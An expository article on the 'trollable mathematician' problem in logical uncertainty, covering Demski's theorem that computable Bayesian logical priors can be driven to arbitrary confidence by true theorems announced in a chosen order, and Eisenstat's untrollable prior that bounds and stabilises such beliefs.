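# The untrollable mathematician: logical priors that an adversary cannot drive to certainty

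## Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

An untrollable mathematician is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as proofs arrive. It resists manipulation by someone who tells it only true theorems but chooses which ones it hears, and when. The name comes from Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Sam Eisenstat found an example of such a reasoner.

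Suppose a mathematician is unsure whether a conjecture is true. Every morning a colleague brings her a new theorem with a correct proof. She checks the proof, accepts the theorem, and updates her confidence in the conjecture by the ordinary rules of probability. The colleague can choose the theorems so that she becomes 99.9% confident that the conjecture is false, some weeks later 99.9% confident that it is true, and so on back and forth indefinitely, even though he never proves or refutes it. Demski called such a colleague a troll, and a mathematician who can be manipulated this way trollable.

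### Logical uncertainty

Nobody can calculate the 10^100th decimal digit of π in a reasonable time, and most people would give each of the ten candidates a probability of about one tenth. Yuan (2016) starts from this example in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* and points out that it is odd because the digit is fixed and nothing random is involved. Mathematicians often hold graded beliefs like this. For instance, before trying any divisors, they could reasonably assign a probability of about 1/ln N to a very large number N being prime.

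Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from known axioms or what a known computation outputs. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish it from more familiar uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of the program's output because we did not see its input, which might depend on a coin toss. Or we may know everything about the set-up and still be unsure, because the program reports whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd and we have not calculated it. Only the second case is logical uncertainty, because we could resolve it by reasoning alone.

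Probability theory can represent uncertainty about a coin flip, but not about a digit of π. If A implies B, then P(A) must be at most P(B), since B is true whenever A is. Suppose B is the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and that this claim is correct. Then B follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B, and anyone who obeys the laws of probability must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. The same is true of every other theorem, so all theorems get probability 1, and their negations get 0, before anyone has done any mathematics. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls the underlying assumption, that an agent already knows all the consequences of its beliefs, logical omniscience.

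*Logical Induction* traces the difficulty to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, and mentions later proposals by Ian Hacking and Paul Christiano to suspend the law for any given implication until someone has proved it. These proposals are sensible, but they do not specify which probabilities to assign before then.

### What a program can check

This discussion uses Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. They consist of a few rules for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. A sentence of PA can state that a certain program prints a certain output, so PA can express claims about the digits of π. Assuming that PA proves only truths, each of its sentences is exactly one of three kinds. A theorem is a sentence that PA proves, such as 2 + 2 = 4. A refutable sentence, such as 2 + 2 = 5, is one whose negation PA proves (Demski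 writes "anti-theorem"). An undecidable sentence is one that PA neither proves nor refutes. Gödel showed that undecidable sentences exist, and the sentence expressing PA's own consistency is one of them.

A logical prior assigns a probability to each of these sentences before the reasoner has heard any theorem. The prior is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy in finite time.

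Yuan gives three conditions for an assignment of probabilities to be what logicians call coherent. A trivial truth such as "A or not A" has probability 1, equivalent sentences have equal probability, and P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B) for any A and B. If "equivalent" means equivalent given the axioms of PA, then every theorem is equivalent to the trivial truth and must have probability 1. This again requires omniscience, and leaves uncertainty only about undecidable sentences. By a result that Yuan credits to Haim Gaifman, such a prior amounts to a probability distribution over the models of PA, which are the structures in which its axioms hold, and every theorem is true in all of them.

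Demski (2016) notes in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that no computable prior can be coherent in that strong sense. If one were, a program could calculate any sentence's probability to within a quarter, then answer "yes" if the result was above one half and "no" otherwise. This program would always halt, answering "yes" to every theorem and "no" to every refutable sentence, and logicians have proved that no such program exists.

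A weaker requirement avoids this problem by treating two sentences as equivalent only when Boolean algebra shows that they are. Boolean algebra deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if–then", and treats any other statement, such as an equation or a claim about all numbers, as a single unit that is either true or false. A list of sentences is propositionally consistent if some assignment of true or false to these units makes every sentence in the list true. With n units there are 2^n assignments, so checking them can be slow, but it always finishes. The list "A", "if A then B", "not B" is inconsistent. The list "every number equals itself", "3 does not equal 3" is propositionally consistent, even though its sentences contradict each other, because Boolean algebra ignores the meaning of "every". In a similar scheme of Demski's, even "every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" count as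 unrelated sentences.

No program can decide full consistency with PA in general, because a contradiction may lie at the end of a proof of any length, so a search that has found none so far may still find one. Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, recalls that Demski's earlier priors avoided this problem by assuming a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Appel also observes that even propositional consistency is too strict a requirement in one respect, because a reasoner that respects it perfectly can never be unsure of the answer to a huge Boolean puzzle, as real reasoners plainly are.

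The simplest prior that meets the weaker standard treats every box as a fair coin toss. A program can calculate its probabilities by counting markings. It gives every theorem a probability above 0, because the correct marking makes all the theorems true. This prior is poor, but it is enough to show how the problem arises.

### Bayes' rule, and a very cheap trick

Write ¬x for the negation of x. The odds of x are P(x) divided by P(¬x), so that a probability of one half means odds of 1 and a probability of one third means odds of 1/2. An announcement is a sentence t that someone shows the reasoner as proved. A Bayesian responds by replacing P(x) with the conditional probability P(x | t), which is P(x and t) divided by P(t). Doing the same for ¬x and dividing one result by the other makes P(t) cancel, and what remains is Bayes' rule in odds form:

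P(x | t) / P(¬x | t) = [P(x) / P(¬x)] × [P(t | x) / P(t | ¬x)]

After an announcement, the new odds of x are the old odds times a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the announcement is if x is true than if x is false. Each further announcement multiplies the odds again. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of x. Demski's real-life example is the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a solid ball is cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds the paradox hard to believe may well trust the axiom less after learning that it implies the paradox.

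That seems a reasonable response to a surprising theorem. Now suppose that, under the coin-tossing prior, x is a conjecture that forms a single box, and someone announces the theorem "if x then 0 = 0". If x is false, the announcement is automatically true, so P(t | ¬x) is 1. If x is true, the announcement holds only if 0 = 0, which for this prior is one more closed box, so P(t | x) is 1/2. The odds of x halve, and its probability drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Announcing "if x then 1 = 1" lowers it to 1/5. After ten such announcements the probability is 1/1025, below a tenth of one percent, although none of the ten theorems has any bearing on x.

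The damage is reversible. If the reasoner now hears 0 = 0, 1 = 1 and the rest stated outright, the ten implications add no information and the probability of x returns to exactly 1/2. More generally, a Bayesian who has heard every theorem in a finite collection ends up with the same probabilities whatever the order. Order matters because there are infinitely many theorems, so at any time the reasoner has heard only a finite number of them, chosen by the troll.

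A more sophisticated prior would assign probability 1 to 0 = 0 from the start. But by Demski's theorem, every computable, propositionally coherent prior that gives no theorem probability 0 has the same weakness for some statement.

### What to ask of a logical prior

Garrabrant and colleagues list many properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty, and four of them matter here. First, the prior should be computable, since otherwise no machine could use it, even in principle. This disqualifies at least one serious proposal, by Marcus Hutter and colleagues in 2013, which does not even have a computable approximation. Second, the prior should give no theorem probability 0, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of 0 and conditioning on an event of probability 0 means dividing by zero. Demski calls this weak non-dogmatism. *Logical Induction* has a stronger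 version, which forbids extreme confidence in any sentence that lacks a proof or disproof. Third, the prior's probabilities should converge as it is updated on more theorems. Fourth, the limiting probabilities should be coherent in the strong sense, with every theorem at 1. The fourth property is compatible with the first because a sequence of computable assignments can approach one that is coherent with PA, even though no single computable assignment is.

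Earlier systems updated on new logical information through a separate, non-Bayesian adjustment. In *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, Demski (2016) wanted a reasoner to respond to a proof in a way that its earlier self would have endorsed. This motivated requiring Bayes' rule as well, since conditional probabilities seemed to record exactly what the earlier self endorsed. Demski constructs a computable prior along these lines but notes that nobody had shown that its beliefs converge.

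Trollability is a specific failure of convergence. Call a sentence unsettled as long as neither it nor its negation follows by Boolean algebra from the theorems announced so far. A prior P is trollable if there is a sentence x and an infinite sequence of theorems t₁, t₂, t₃, … such that x stays unsettled throughout and, for every ε > 0, P(x | t₁ ∧ … ∧ tₙ) is below ε for infinitely many n and above 1 − ε for infinitely many n.

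The definition combines two faults that can also occur separately. The first is near-certainty without justification. If a troll endlessly announces statements like "if x then 0 = 0" and "if x then 1 = 1", the coin-tossing prior's probability for x converges to 0, even though no proof supports that value. The second is endless oscillation, which need not come near certainty. If the troll alternates between statements like "if x then 0 = 0" and "if not x then 1 = 1", using a new equation each time, the probability moves between 1/2 and 1/3 forever. A reader of Demski's post suggested that fluctuation within a fixed range might be good enough. Perhaps it is for some purposes, but such a reasoner never settles on a probability for x.

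A third fault, which the definition does not cover, is that beliefs might converge under every order of announcement but to different values under different orders, much as rearranging the terms of certain infinite series changes their sum. Two mathematicians with the same prior who hear the same theorems in different orders could then disagree forever about an undecidable sentence. A bound that keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1 therefore defeats the troll as defined, but dealing with oscillation and dependence on order requires further arguments.

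Demski argues that a troll can equally well target a sentence that PA will eventually prove, and make the reasoner arbitrarily wrong about it until the proof is found. This is his reply to the objection that trolling may not matter because the sentences whose probabilities never settle are the undecidable ones. A reasoner that searches for proofs on its own may also troll itself, since it too meets theorems in some order, and that order may be a bad one. Demski's *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* (2016) describes the troll as only a personification of a bad order inside the reasoner's own theorem-prover.

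### The posts and their dates

Demski wrote the trolling post in the first five months of 2016, although the Alignment Forum dates it 28 January 2018. The Forum's date is later than both the post announcing Eisenstat's answer, dated 23 January 2018, and *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, which is dated 20 May 2016 and opens by referring back to the trolling post. The trolling post was not written before early 2016, because it takes up a question left open by *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, which builds on a post about betting arguments in logic that MIRI listed as new in its February 2016 newsletter. The 2018 date probably reflects the transfer of posts from an older site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum.

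Demski's main theorem in the post concerned a reasoner that updates on the fact that a sentence is provable. The post also includes a proof, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, for the simpler case of updating on the sentence itself. By June 2016, in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski had come to think that the whole approach rested on faulty assumptions about the importance of the Bayesian update. *Logical Induction*, published that September, introduced a method whose probabilities do converge, but it does not compute them by conditioning a fixed prior on theorems.

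In January 2018, Demski (2018) presented a prior by Eisenstat in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. The prior is computable and updates by Bayes' rule, but the troll cannot drive it to certainty because it conditions on slightly more than the bare fact that a theorem is true. Its beliefs also converge to a limit that does not depend on the order of the announcements. MIRI's *February 2018 Newsletter* (2018) listed the post as new, which supports the January date. By 1 February, Appel was calling the prior "a rather fundamental advance" and trying to extend it. Demski drew *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* (2018) by hand as a talk for Sören Elverlin's AI Safety Reading Group, and it was published on 20 March.

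## How true theorems in a chosen order can control belief

The simpler version of the trolling theorem, in which the reasoner updates on the announced sentence itself, applies to any prior P that is computable, respects Boolean algebra and gives no theorem probability 0. For any sentence x with probability strictly between 0 and 1, the troll needs true theorems that lower x's probability as far as he likes, and others that raise it again.

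### Finding a theorem that the reasoner underrates

The troll begins with a theorem t that the reasoner would doubt if it supposed x to be true, so that P(t | x) is at most 1/2. Such a theorem always exists because the theorems and refutable sentences of PA are inseparable, meaning that no program that halts on every sentence can answer "yes" to all theorems and "no" to all refutable sentences, whatever it answers for undecidable ones. A search through all possible proofs does tell theorems from refutable sentences, but it never ends on an undecidable sentence. This answers a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* who objected that anyone can tell provable from disprovable sentences.

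To prove inseparability, suppose that a sorting program S always halts. Using Gödel's methods, we can write a sentence g which states that S answers "no" when given g. If S answers "no", then g is true, and PA can prove it by following the run of S step by step, so S has answered "no" to a theorem. If S answers "yes", PA can prove in the same way that S does not answer "no", so S has answered "yes" to a sentence that PA refutes. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (Cheng, 2022) discusses several equivalent forms of a stronger property that PA has. In one of them, a single program takes any such sorter and returns a sentence that the sorter gets wrong.

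A computable prior would provide a sorter that calculates P(s | x) for a sentence s and answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2. Every sorter misclassifies some theorem or refutable sentence, so either some theorem t has P(t | x) at most 1/2, or some refutable sentence c has P(c | x) above 1/2. In the second case, ¬c is a theorem with probability below 1/2 given x, so in both cases the troll has a theorem whose probability given x is at most 1/2.

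The sorter may run forever, because a computable prior yields only approximations of P(s | x), however close. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) defines computing a probability in the same way. If P(s | x) is exactly 1/2, the approximations may never reveal whether it is above 1/2. To guarantee that the sorter halts, let it calculate P(s | x) to within 0.1 and compare that estimate with 1/2. Since it now always halts, it must make a mistake, and the mistake gives the troll a theorem t with P(t | x) at most 0.6. Any constant below 1 would do for what follows, but 1/2 keeps the arithmetic simple.

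### Pushing a belief down and up

The troll now announces x→t ("if x then t"), which is a theorem because t is one and anything implies a theorem. As with "if x then 0 = 0", the likelihood ratio is P(t | x) divided by 1, so the odds of x at least halve. The announcement also makes t more likely. If x and t start out independent with probability 1/2 each, the announcement rules out only "x and not t", which had probability 1/4. The probability of x then falls to 1/3, and the probability of t rises to 2/3.

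The troll can repeat this because the updated probabilities meet the same conditions as the original ones. They are still computable, since they are ratios of computable numbers, and they still respect Boolean algebra. They also still give every theorem a positive probability, because the conjunction of two theorems is a theorem. So there is another theorem that the reasoner now underrates given x, and the troll halves the odds of x again by announcing that x implies this theorem. Starting from 1/2, n announcements bring the probability of x down to 1/(1 + 2ⁿ) or lower, so ten are again enough to reach 1/1025. With the cautious constant of 0.6, it takes fourteen to get below one in a thousand.

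Demski's example of the axiom of choice follows the same arithmetic. Suppose a mathematician gives the axiom a probability of 90%, but thinks that even if it is true there is only a 10% chance that the Banach–Tarski paradox holds. When she learns that the axiom implies the paradox, she multiplies her odds of 9 to 1 by 0.1, which lowers her probability for the axiom to about 47%. For her, the paradox is real evidence against the axiom. Bayes' rule treats the troll's consequences the same way, even though they are true whether or not x is, and seem improbable only because the reasoner has not yet worked them out.

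To raise the probability of x, the troll applies the trick to ¬x. He finds a refutable sentence c with P(c | ¬x) at least 1/2 and announces c→x, which is a theorem because a refutable sentence implies anything. The announced sentence has probability 1 if x is true, but at most 1/2 if x is false, because then it holds only if c is false too. Updating on it therefore at least doubles the odds of x.

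### Why the beliefs never settle

The troll can now push the odds of x below 1/2, then above 2, then below 1/4, then above 4, and so on with ever wider bounds. The probability of x therefore does not converge, and the prior is trollable. Moving the probability from 1/1025 to 1024/1025 takes at most twenty announcements.

The pushes can continue only if none of them moves the probability of x to exactly 0 or 1, where it would stay. This never happens to an undecidable x if the prior gives positive probability to every propositionally consistent sentence, as the coin-tossing prior does. Neither x nor ¬x ever contradicts a theorem, so both keep positive probability. A prior without this property might get stuck and become certain about a sentence that PA never decides, which is also a flaw.

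Demski inserts the troll's announcements between the entries of an ordinary list of all the theorems, targeting more and more sentences as the list goes on. The reasoner eventually hears every theorem, but its beliefs about the target sentences still fail to converge.

### Updating on the existence of a proof

Perhaps the reasoner should update on the fact that a sentence t has a proof rather than on t itself, since the proof's existence is what it has learned. Demski's main theorem covers this case. The reasoner updates on □t, read as "PA proves t", and handles □ by the rules of GLS, a provability logic whose consequences a program can check. GLS includes the principle □t→t, which means that whatever PA proves is true.

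*Naturalistic Logical Updates* explains the choice. Demski wanted a reasoner to treat another machine's proof exactly as it treats its own. GLS makes this possible because learning □t raises the probability of t to 1. A weaker logic, GL, contains only the principles about provability that PA itself can prove. Under GL, □t would be compatible with t being false, so the reasoner would learn little about t from a proof. Demski hoped that some prior of this kind would also converge.

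The change does break the simple trick, because the reasoner now learns that PA *proves* x→t. If x is false but PA cannot refute it, then x→t is true, but PA does not necessarily prove it. The likelihood of the announcement given ¬x can therefore fall below 1.

The troll gets around this by targeting ◊x, which means "PA does not refute x". If ◊x is false, PA proves ¬x and therefore x→t for every t, so the announcement is again certain to be true. If ◊x is true, the announcement has probability P(□(x→t) | ◊x), and inseparability provides a theorem t for which this is at most about 1/2. Suppose instead that the value were well above 1/2 for every theorem. PA cannot prove both x→c and x→¬c without refuting x, so the value would be well below 1/2 for every refutable c, and the prior would again yield an impossible sorter. The odds of ◊x therefore roughly halve with each announcement. Under GLS,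 x implies ◊x, so the probability of x cannot exceed that of ◊x and falls with it. Applying the same steps to ¬x raises the probability of x.

Demski's own proof uses a lemma that has one inequality backwards, treating "PA does not refute t" as no more probable than "PA proves t". The theorem still holds because the direct argument above does not need the lemma.

The change protects the reasoner a little. The troll can push x down only while the reasoner gives some probability to PA refuting x, and can push it up only while the reasoner gives some probability to PA proving x. Demski argues that for some undecidable sentences the reasoner must always give both possibilities some probability. Otherwise a program could sort theorems from refutable sentences by waiting to see which possibility the reasoner ruled out, assuming the program can recognise a probability of exactly 0. Demski considers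 updating on the sentence itself "a little worse", but both methods fail.

### Can the reasoner learn to expect the troll?

Somebody at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner's real mistake was to ignore where its information came from. If someone draws balls at random from a pit and most are red, the pit is probably mostly red. A run of red balls is much weaker evidence of this if someone is choosing which balls to show. Similarly, a reasoner that expects to hear evidence against x should not change its belief when that evidence arrives.

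A commenter discussing a critique of Bayesianism by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2017) made a similar proposal for a case in which an adversary tosses a coin ten times and reveals only the heads. The commenter suggested giving some prior probability to the hypothesis that the evidence is selected, so that this hypothesis becomes the most probable as more heads are revealed.

A reasoner that learned to predict the troll quickly enough might lose only a limited amount of confidence in x. If it already gives an announcement a high probability, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds of x barely change. The speed of learning matters because the troll can succeed without halving the odds each time, as long as the product of all the ratios goes to 0. That can happen even if the ratios approach 1. For example, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … goes to 0, but 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … converges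 to 1/2.

Demski's follow-up post of May 2016 rules this out with a simple troll. The troll goes through all the theorems of PA, y₁, y₂, y₃, …, in any order a program can generate, and announces x→y₁, x→y₂, x→y₃, …. Demski works with GLS, but the argument is easier to follow when the reasoner updates on the sentences themselves. The ratio for each announcement is the probability of the next y given x and the earlier ones. Multiplying the first n ratios gives P(y₁ ∧ … ∧ yₙ | x), the original prior's probability, given x, that all n theorems are true.

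Suppose this product never fell below some positive number q. A program could then use coin tosses to go through every sentence of arithmetic and mark it true or false, each time using the probability that P assigns given the marks so far. With probability at least P(x) × q, it would mark x and every theorem of PA as true. The sentences marked true would then form a completion of PA, a consistent theory that contains all the theorems and decides every sentence. But Jockusch and Soare proved that no coin-tossing program has a positive chance of producing a completion of PA, as *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) recounts. So the product goes to 0, and so does the probability of x.

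This is surprising, because the troll can be completely predictable. He might list theorems in order of the length of their shortest proofs, and the reasoner might have far more computing power than he does. Demski had hoped that a troll would need more computing power than his target, but this example shows otherwise. The troll succeeds because a reasoner who supposes x can expect x→yₙ only by also expecting yₙ, and no computable prior that respects Boolean algebra can do this well enough for all theorems at once. Demski takes x to be undecidable, but the calculation also works if x is a theorem that the troll never announces outright.

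The argument assumes that the prior is computable, respects Boolean algebra, and gives positive probability to x and to every theorem. It also assumes that the troll eventually uses every theorem, and that the reasoner receives its theorems passively, since a reasoner that has already proved a theorem learns nothing when the troll announces it. Demski accepts that a reasoner is safe from the troll if it is fast enough to stay ahead of him without changing the order of its own search. If it stays ahead by guessing what he will announce next and proving that first, the troll is still choosing which theorems it proves.

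Giving up computability would get around the result. Mercier and colleagues construct priors that give every theorem probability 1, so a troll cannot change them by revealing theorems. A program can produce guesses that eventually approach each probability, but it can never determine how close its current guess is. Mercier and colleagues conclude, however, that such a prior is as useless in practice as one that cannot be defined in arithmetic.

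Demski's argument also assumes that the reasoner updates on the truth or provability of x→yₙ but not on the fact that someone chose to announce x→yₙ at that moment. That choice is what matters in the ball pit, so the argument does not fully rule out the ball-pit suggestion. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes the trolling post as having left open whether some such side information could help, and Eisenstat's prior succeeds by using the announcement itself. Demski returned in 2020 to the separate problem of reasoning well about a source that selects its evidence.

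### Misleading oneself

A reasoner's own search for proofs can have the same effect as a troll, even if few reasoners will ever meet one. A theorem-prover that explores a conjecture x by deriving its consequences will produce many statements of the form x→y, like those on the simple troll's list, and some of the y's will be theorems that the reasoner has not yet recognised.

nostalgebraist tested how much harm ordinary logical facts can do. The test started with a row of statements, each with probability 0.7 and independent of the rest, and then updated on the fact that each one implies the next. With three statements the last rose to 0.95, with five to 0.99, and with ten to 0.99988. The effect does not depend on starting above one half. If ten statements all start at 1/2, the same updates take the last to 10/11 and the first to 1/11.

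Nobody selected these implications to deceive. nostalgebraist worried that even a fair process will sometimes produce a run of facts that all push beliefs in the same direction, unless something about the order prevents it. In the trolling post, Demski had asked whether there are principles for choosing which proofs to look for next that avoid misleading oneself. In the follow-up, Demski wrote that it was not yet known whether any order of proofs would make the beliefs converge.

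## Eisenstat's prior: each theorem as the next draw

Eisenstat's prior reuses a method Demski had published about six years earlier for generating mathematical theories at random. Eisenstat changed what the reasoner treats as evidence when it hears a theorem.

### Theories generated at random

In 2012 Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability*, described a random process that builds up a theory one sentence at a time. It needs a fixed distribution over single sentences, μ, which gives every sentence a positive weight. Demski's μ writes out a sentence symbol by symbol, choosing each symbol at random, so long sentences are rarer than short ones. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, restates the process with a simpler weight, 2^−length. It then runs as follows:

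1. Draw a sentence from μ. If it contradicts itself, discard it and draw again.
2. Draw another sentence from μ. If it is inconsistent with the sentences kept so far, discard it and draw again.
3. Repeat step 2 forever.

The prior probability P(φ) of a sentence φ is the chance that φ ever appears in the resulting sequence. Either φ or ¬φ is bound to appear eventually, because the sentences kept so far can never exclude both, and every draw has a chance of producing one that is still possible. So P(φ) and P(¬φ) add up to 1.

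In Demski's 2012 version, a theory counted as inconsistent if any logical proof led from it to a contradiction, which no program can check. Demski therefore gave a procedure that searches each random theory for contradictions, and searches longer each round. Its estimates approach P(φ), but nobody running it can tell how close they are. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a later variant, by Benja Fallenstein, Demski and a third researcher, which draws computer programs that print lists of sentences. This variant has the same difficulty, and needs a halting oracle to decide which lists to keep.

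Eisenstat's prior discards a sentence only if it is propositionally inconsistent with the earlier ones, which a program can check. Demski says in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that this was not new. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the draws as the sequence of theorems that the reasoner hears. When the nth theorem announced is t, the reasoner conditions on the event "the nth draw was t".

Under the older reading, a reasoner that learns t conditions on t appearing somewhere in the sequence. That reasoner is still trollable, because the prior satisfies every assumption of the trolling theorem. Eisenstat's reasoner avoids this by conditioning on t being the next draw.

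### A fact and its announcement

The Monty Hall problem shows why this matters. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. You pick door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat. Should you switch to door 2?

If you learn only that the car is not behind door 3, you have no reason to switch. That fact holds whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2, so each has probability 1/2. But you also learned that the host *opened* door 3. Suppose he always opens a door that you did not pick and that hides a goat, choosing at random if there are two. If the car is behind door 1, your pick, he opens door 3 half the time. If it is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. He is twice as likely to open door 3 in the second case, so door 2 has probability 2/3 and you should switch.

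Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* points out that the answer depends on the host's rule. If he opens the same door every time, whatever is behind it, the chances are even. If he opens a door only when you have picked the winning one, you should keep your original choice.

In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern discuss when one can safely update on a fact rather than on its announcement. The two updates agree exactly when the announcement is equally probable in every situation in which it is true, which they show is rather rare. They also warn that updating on the announcement requires knowing how probable it would have been in each situation, which often nobody knows. Eisenstat's prior deals with this by having the reasoner assume that announcements are draws from μ. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski describes this as the usual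 Bayesian trick of modelling the sequence of observations explicitly.

### Where the halving argument fails

The troll's halving trick, announcing x→t for a theorem t that the reasoner doubts, works because x→t is certainly true if x is false.

Eisenstat's reasoner instead considers the probability that x→t would be the next draw. If x is false, x→t is certain to appear eventually, but infinitely many sentences could appear next, so the chance that x→t is the next one is tiny. That chance is also tiny if x is true. The likelihood ratio is now one small number divided by another, and it need not fall to 1/2.

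A toy example, which does not come from Demski or Eisenstat, shows how large the difference can be. Let μ give weight 1/4 to a sentence A, 1/4 to ¬A, and 1/40 to each of ten unrelated sentences B₁ to B₁₀ and each of their negations. A real μ would also give some weight to compound sentences such as A→B₁, but suppose that weight is small enough to ignore. Before any announcement, A and the B's each have probability 1/2 and are all independent.

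The troll announces A→B₁. This rules out the combination "A true, B₁ false" and leaves three others. A reasoner that conditions only on the truth of A→B₁ gives each of them 1/3, so the probability of A falls to 1/3. Eisenstat's reasoner gives 21/44 to the combination in which A and B₁ are both true, and 11/44 and 12/44 to the two in which A is false, because, as with the doors, the announcement was more probable in one of the remaining combinations than in the others. The probability of A therefore falls only to 21/44, or about 0.477.

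To get these numbers, consider what the reasoner expects to happen next. Suppose k of the implications A→Bᵢ are still in play, meaning that the troll has announced them but their B's remain open. Only four kinds of draw matter. Drawing A makes A true, and drawing ¬A makes it false. Drawing one of the k sentences ¬Bᵢ also makes A false, because A would imply Bᵢ. Drawing one of the k sentences Bᵢ makes that implication redundant and leaves k − 1 in play. If pₖ is the probability of A with k implications in play, then

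pₖ = (10 + k·pₖ₋₁) / (20 + 2k), with p₀ = 1/2.

| Implications announced | P(A), updating on the fact | P(A), updating on the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.456 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.403 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.337 |

Using more B's would hardly help the troll. If he splits the same total weight among more pairs, the next draw is still A, ¬A, some Bᵢ or some ¬Bᵢ, each with probability 1/4. Drawing a Bᵢ leaves the reasoner almost where it was, with one implication fewer. If it changed nothing, the probability p of A would satisfy p = 1/4 + p/4, which gives p = 1/3. Losing an implication makes A slightly more likely, so p always stays a little above 1/3.

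### How far a belief can move

The general bound takes one line to prove. While φ is unsettled, the next draw could be φ, and the chance of this is at least μ(φ). (Discarding inconsistent sentences can only increase it, since the remaining sentences share out the discarded weight.) If φ is drawn, φ is true, so the probability of φ is at least μ(φ). The next draw could equally be ¬φ, with a chance of at least μ(¬φ). Therefore, after any announcements that leave φ unsettled,

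μ(φ) ≤ P(φ) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ).

In the toy example these limits are 1/4 and 3/4. They do not depend on what the troll has announced, so he cannot bring the probability of φ arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and the prior is untrollable by definition.

Researchers had already wanted a floor of this kind. According to Hahn, participants at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 thought a sentence of length ℓ should have a prior probability of at least 2^−ℓ unless logic rules it out, so that the prior gives some weight to anything that might turn out to be true. Demski's 2012 prior has this floor before any theorems are announced, and Eisenstat's way of updating keeps it after every announcement.

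### Calculating the probabilities

A program that can calculate μ can calculate all of this to any accuracy. The chance that the next draw is a particular allowed sentence s is μ(s) divided by the total weight of all sentences still allowed. To estimate that total, the program lists sentences until the unlisted ones have negligible weight, and checks whether each listed sentence is propositionally consistent with the sequence so far.

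To find the probability of φ, the program goes through possible continuations of the sequence. It adds up the probabilities of those that make φ true and, separately, of those that make φ false, and stops when the remaining probability is smaller than the allowed error. It always stops eventually, because while φ is unsettled, each draw has a probability of at least μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) of settling it. The probability that φ is still unsettled after m more draws is therefore at most (1 − μ(φ) − μ(¬φ))^m. For A in the toy example, this bound is below one in a thousand after ten draws.

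"Computable" means only that the calculation eventually ends, and for most sentences it would take too long to run in practice. If φ and ¬φ each have a weight of about 2⁻⁵⁰, the program may have to consider sequences of around 10¹⁵ draws, and the time for each consistency check can grow exponentially.

### Why the beliefs converge

The bounds allow a sentence's probability to oscillate forever between, say, 0.35 and 0.65. The reasoner expects each sentence or its negation to appear eventually, which would take every probability to 0 or 1. But a troll who announces only theorems of PA will never announce an undecidable sentence or its negation, so this expectation does not prevent the oscillation.

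Let x be a sentence that the announcements never settle, and let ε be a small margin. Let Φ be a finite set of sentences that includes x and ¬x, and is large enough that the total weight μ gives to sentences outside Φ is less than ε times the combined weight of x and ¬x. For example, if x and ¬x together weigh 1/100 and ε is 1/100, the sentences outside Φ must together weigh less than 1/10,000.

If we draw sentences until x is settled, x and ¬x are both still possible at each step, and together they are more than 1/ε times as likely to be drawn as all the sentences outside Φ combined. So the chance that any outside sentence appears before x is settled is less than ε, whatever the troll has already announced. Demski originally chose Φ in a more complicated way, and a reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician* suggested choosing it by weight alone.

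If Φ contains k sentences, there are at most 2^k combinations of truth values for them. An announcement such as "if x then y" may permanently rule out some of these combinations. Since there are only finitely many to rule out, there is a time N after which the announcements rule out no more.

After time N, new announcements can affect the probability of x only through sentences outside Φ. As long as the imagined draws stay inside Φ, their relative chances depend on the weights in μ and the surviving combinations, neither of which changes after N. We have just seen that the draws stay inside Φ until x is settled, except with probability below ε. The probability of x therefore stays within ε of a fixed number from time N on. Since ε can be as small as we like, the probability of x converges.

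This stops the simple troll of *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, who announces x→yₙ for every theorem yₙ in turn. Eisenstat's reasoner doesn't try to predict the troll. Only finitely many of the yₙ have any appreciable weight, and for the rest, the reasoner expects to hear about x long before it hears about yₙ or ¬yₙ, so learning x→yₙ barely changes its probability for x.

### The limit and the order of theorems

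The proof also shows that the order of the announcements does not affect the limiting probabilities. A combination of truth values within Φ is eventually ruled out if some finite collection of announced sentences contradicts it. Any order of the same sentences eventually includes that whole collection, so the same combinations survive. The limits under two different orders are therefore within 2ε of each other for every ε, so they are equal. Two mathematicians who start with the same μ and eventually hear the same theorems will converge to the same probabilities, even for undecidable sentences.

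It does matter which sentences they hear. In the toy example, a troll who announces the ten implications and never mentions the B's leaves A's probability at 0.337 forever. If he also announces the B's, it returns to 1/2. So a troll can still mislead this reasoner permanently by omitting sentences, but not by reordering a complete list.

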